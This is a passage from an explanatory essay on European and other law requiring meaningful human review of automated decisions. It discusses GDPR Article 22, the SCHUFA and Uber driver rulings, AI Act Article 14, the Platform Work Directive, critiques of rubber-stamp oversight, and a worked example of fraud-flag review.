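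A fair comparison would count successful interventions, harmful interventions and averted accidents over the same number of miles or flights. Aviation has had confidential reporting schemes for decades. These help, but they depend on people recognising that something important happened and describing it fully. Automatic logs are more complete, but they help only if someone reads them in time. The recorder on the Lion Air aircraft had logged the first crew's use of the cutout switches, but investigators recovered it only after the second crew had crashed.

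## Laws and court rulings on human involvement

Someone who has lost a job or a loan because of software usually wants a person to review the case and change the result. Several laws now give people a right to this. These laws indicate what legislators and judges expect of the people involved in automated decisions, but not whether those people can meet the expectations.

### A right against decisions made only by software

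Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 22 normally requires a gate, and these two exceptions replace it with a switch that somebody operates only if the affected person complains.

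The article's main weakness is the word "solely". Read literally, it would let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every case. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities partly prevent this. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that they require more than symbolic involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

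Another gap arises when one organisation calculates a score and another uses it to make a decision. In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA wouldn't tell her how it had weighted her data, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled (case C-634/21) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no one who could be required to explain the score, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

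The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores motorists from their cars' sensors and sells the scores to insurers. But the ruling doesn't settle how strongly a score has to influence the decision. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal, which made this an easy case. An influence as weak as the AI's in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment would probably fall outside the ruling, even though it was enough to make professionals discriminate against women.

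### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Drivers have brought claims against Uber under Article 22 in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. The court ruled against Uber in the first judgment, on February 24, 2021 (ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:1415, listed in Zwenne, 2022). The judgment contains little information about Uber's reviewers because the court ruled without hearing Uber's side. Uber said it hadn't known about the case, according to ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm*.

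On March 11, 2021, the Amsterdam court decided a similar case in which both sides took part. Uber's software flagged possible fraud, and the company closed an account only if two employees on its risk team agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. The court accepted this as human involvement.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on April 4, 2023 (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793). Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a release from the group that supported the drivers, quotes the court as saying that the review wasn't "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers in Kraków had. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that the court found a breach of Article 22 for only three of the four drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, which made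 real human involvement plausible.

The court based its finding on what Uber failed to prove. The judgment doesn't establish whether Uber's reviewers studied each case carefully or approved every flag without reading it. An interview is also an imperfect sign of meaningful human involvement, because an employee could hold one and still have no power to reject the software's conclusion. But it is sensible for a court to look for one, since an interview leaves a record and can bring out facts that the software lacks.

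Uber said that it had carried out meaningful human review and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

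A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. The authority found that nobody took part when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or blocked them temporarily or permanently for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that had received the original complaint. The fraud flags included apparent detours to inflate fares, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). The incidents date from 2018 to 2022.

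Uber is appealing the decision. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that it deactivated only 126 European drivers over low ratings in 2021. The dispute about permanent blocks is factual, and records of who handled each case should help resolve it. The decision also treats a temporary block as significant, which is reasonable because a driver can't earn through the app while blocked.

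Metikoš criticises another part of the 2023 rulings, which limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. Under the Dutch interpretation, a company that adds a genuine human reviewer may no longer have to explain its algorithm, even if the decision still rests mostly on the algorithm's output. Drivers would then get better decisions but have one less way to check them.

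Many small decisions can together count as significant. In a related ruling on the same day, the appeal court found that Uber's pricing affected drivers considerably because successive fares determined their income. A foundation, WIE International, has since started a class action over automated pay and the allocation of rides. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation's summary of its claim, cites consultants' preliminary estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year.

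### Article 14 of the AI Act, duty by duty

The GDPR protects the person affected by a decision. The EU's AI Act also regulates how companies build the system. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI that companies use to hire, evaluate or dismiss workers, and AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The overseer must then be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

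| What the overseer must be able to do | A difficulty in practice |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | People miss faults when they have other work to do |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training reduced it only partly in Skitka's experiment |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An employer may discourage people from using this power |
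| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Some systems, such as a car at a junction, may have no safe place to stop |

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though legislators can exempt the police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

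These duties cover most of what the laboratory and accident evidence suggests people need, but they set no minimum time per case and no maximum rate of missed errors. A company could give its overseers everything the duties require and still have a team that catches few mistakes. Regulators will have to decide whether "effectively" requires evidence of results or only of good design.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in 2025. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) gives December 2027 as the new date for most companies. The Commission proposed August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

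### Rights for platform workers and device owners

The Platform Work Directive sets more specific duties for companies such as Uber. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must employ enough people to oversee its automated systems, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It may not dismiss or discipline these overseers for doing so. At least every two years, it must evaluate the systems' effects, with workers' representatives involved.

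A platform must give a worker written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect, and the worker can request a review. The platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. These rights don't depend on being an employee. That matters because, as *The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026) reports, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in January 2026 that Uber drivers were independent contractors.

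The protection for overseers is the directive's most useful addition, since a reviewer who fears punishment has little real authority. But protection from dismissal is easier to enforce than protection from subtler pressure, such as a manager setting a target for cases per hour to reduce overrides.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given people who own, rent or lease a connected product a right to the data it generates, free of charge and, where relevant and technically feasible, in real time. They can also have the data sent to another company. A household could use its heating records to show that a thermostat had misread the temperature, and a patient could send data from a device to a different analysis service.

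The Data Act gives people access to data but not control over devices, so it wouldn't have let the patients who built insulin systems command their pumps. It also wouldn't have given the neighbours access to data from the noise monitor in Plaça del Sol, because they neither owned nor rented it. Manufacturers can also withhold what their software infers from the raw data, which may include the conclusion a user wants to dispute.

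### An independent reviewer or a well-placed one

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in a report of September 14, 2026, that the "mere presence" of a person does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee argues that human reviewers need enough information and independence to form a view not simply shaped by the software's output. Crick adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

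The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger safeguards than the country has now. A 2025 act relaxed the rules inherited from the GDPR, allowing organisations to automate most significant decisions if they offer safeguards such as human intervention on request. The UK's data protection regulator is less worried than the committee, and told it that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee's recommendations have no legal force, and the government's reply was due by November 14, 2026 (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, *AI & Human Rights*).

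Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations that use software agents. It recommends that they choose significant checkpoints where an agent needs a person's approval, such as before a high-stakes or irreversible action. It also recommends that they check over time that this oversight still works.

The British committee is mainly concerned with who reviews a decision and under what conditions, while Singapore's checkpoints determine when the review happens. An organisation needs to get both right. The Waymo worker in Austin reviewed the situation at the right time, just before the car passed a school bus, but gave the wrong answer. Even an excellent reviewer wastes time if the checkpoints are badly chosen. To choose them well, someone has to foresee which actions will matter. Payments and deletions are easy to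 list, but a harmless-looking change to an account name is easier to overlook.

### Whether requiring a person can do harm

Ben Wagner argued in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) that the law can make matters worse by treating each decision as either a person's or a machine's. Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people merely rubber-stamp software's decisions. The paper's cases are self-driving cars, border searches and social media moderation. Such approval can exempt a company from the rules on automated decisions. It can also make the person who gives it liable for something they didn't control, a problem known as the moral crumple zone.

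The SCHUFA and Uber rulings address part of this criticism, since in both cases judges refused to treat a person's formal role as conclusive. But the rulings protect the borrower and the driver, and would not help a reviewer in Kraków who was blamed for a wrongful dismissal.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies and argues more broadly that people are often unable to perform the oversight these policies demand. It argues that the requirement therefore gives false reassurance, which lets governments adopt flawed or controversial algorithms they would otherwise have had to improve or abandon. Experiments strongly support the first claim. The second is plausible, but a review of policies can't show how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they hadn't been able to promise a human check.

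Poland's job centres come close to what Green describes. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support, and advisers could override it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

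The EDPS accepts much of the criticism but concludes that organisations should define the overseer's role properly. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it lists four conditions: a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the system's risks. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, illustrates the need for the last condition. In the EDPS's account, staff had the power and understanding to stop wrong notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy.

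The EDPS also recommends testing. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells screeners whether they noticed. Agreement rates are harder to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This rate alone doesn't show whether officers thought for themselves, because perfect reviewers would also agree with the system 95% of the time if it were right that often. Auditors need to know what officers did in the cases where it was wrong.

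Other replies put more responsibility on institutions. A proposal by Johann Laux, described by the EDPS, would require organisations to justify using a system, rotate the people who oversee it, publish test results and answer for failures in court. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships among professionals, developers and affected people. For example, software that sounds certain may discourage a professional from asking a colleague, and developers who never visit a workplace may misunderstand its needs. The argument fits the Uber case, in which a conversation with the driver was decisive, but Banks offers a theory and doesn't test whether such contact reduces errors.

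Green's remedy is also institutional. Agencies would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review their evidence before they used the algorithm. The EDPS likewise rejects using people to compensate for a defective system. The remaining disagreement is about what should happen when nobody can prove that the overseers are effective. Regulators can reasonably demand such proof before use if a system makes frequent, checkable mistakes. If errors are too rare for such proof, they would have to rely more on audits and on making the organisation pay for the harm.

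### A driver and a detour

A platform's software might flag a trip as fraud because the driver's phone recorded a route four kilometres longer than predicted. The driver took the longer route because the police had closed a road, but the platform's data don't include the closure.

A reviewer who sees only the route, the fare and a fraud score lacks the relevant knowledge, however intelligent or well trained, and adding a second reviewer who sees the same information doesn't help. The simplest remedy is to ask the driver, who may also be able to use the Data Act to get location data from their own car to support their explanation. The GDPR's right of access can cover the platform's data about the trip.

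Calling flagged drivers takes time, but probably less than a large platform might claim. Suppose 500 of its 100,000 drivers cheat in a given month, and the software flags 90% of the cheats and 1% of the honest drivers. It flags 450 cheats and 995 honest drivers, so about 69% of the flagged drivers are innocent. Spending half an hour on each case, including a phone call, would take about 720 hours, the monthly work of four or five people. Spending two minutes on each would take about 48 hours but leave no time to call anyone.

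The reviewer also needs authority to reject the flag. Uber's rule that two employees had to agree gave each of them a veto, but how much this protects drivers depends on whether the two judge independently. Suppose each reviewer recognises 60% of the innocent drivers and correctly confirms 90% of the cheats. If they judge independently, about 159 innocent drivers and 365 cheats lose their accounts. If the second reviewer always copies the first, about 398 innocent drivers and 405 cheats lose theirs. The written rule is the same in both cases, so a court or regulator has to find out how the second reviewer works.

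Finally, the driver needs a quick answer. Even a two-week investigation, which is short for a company, leaves the driver without income for a long time. If the suspected fraud is small and the evidence uncertain, the platform could let the driver keep working during the review. The GDPR and the directive don't generally require this.

### Decisions outside these laws

Most decisions by connected devices don't qualify for human review under any of these laws. Article 22 applies only to decisions that use personal data and significantly affect the person they concern. Lowering a blind or warming a room by two degrees will rarely meet that standard. A car's decision to brake can kill someone, but it isn't a decision about an identified person the way a loan refusal is.

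The AI Act fills only some of these gaps. An ordinary home thermostat isn't on its list of high-risk uses. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Uber's fraud software applied dozens of rules, according to BDK Advokati, so a similar system might fall outside Article 14 even when someone loses their livelihood because of it. The GDPR has no such exclusion. The Platform Work Directive covers both kinds of automated system, but only on platforms, so it doesn't cover a packer in a conventional warehouse.

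A lockout like Xcel's would be a difficult case in Europe. Lawyers could argue that it significantly affects a frail customer, or that many small adjustments add up to a significant effect, as Uber's fares did. But the right to have a person review the decision a week later would do little for a customer whose home is overheating now. That customer needs to be able to change the thermostat immediately, and none of these laws clearly guarantees that.
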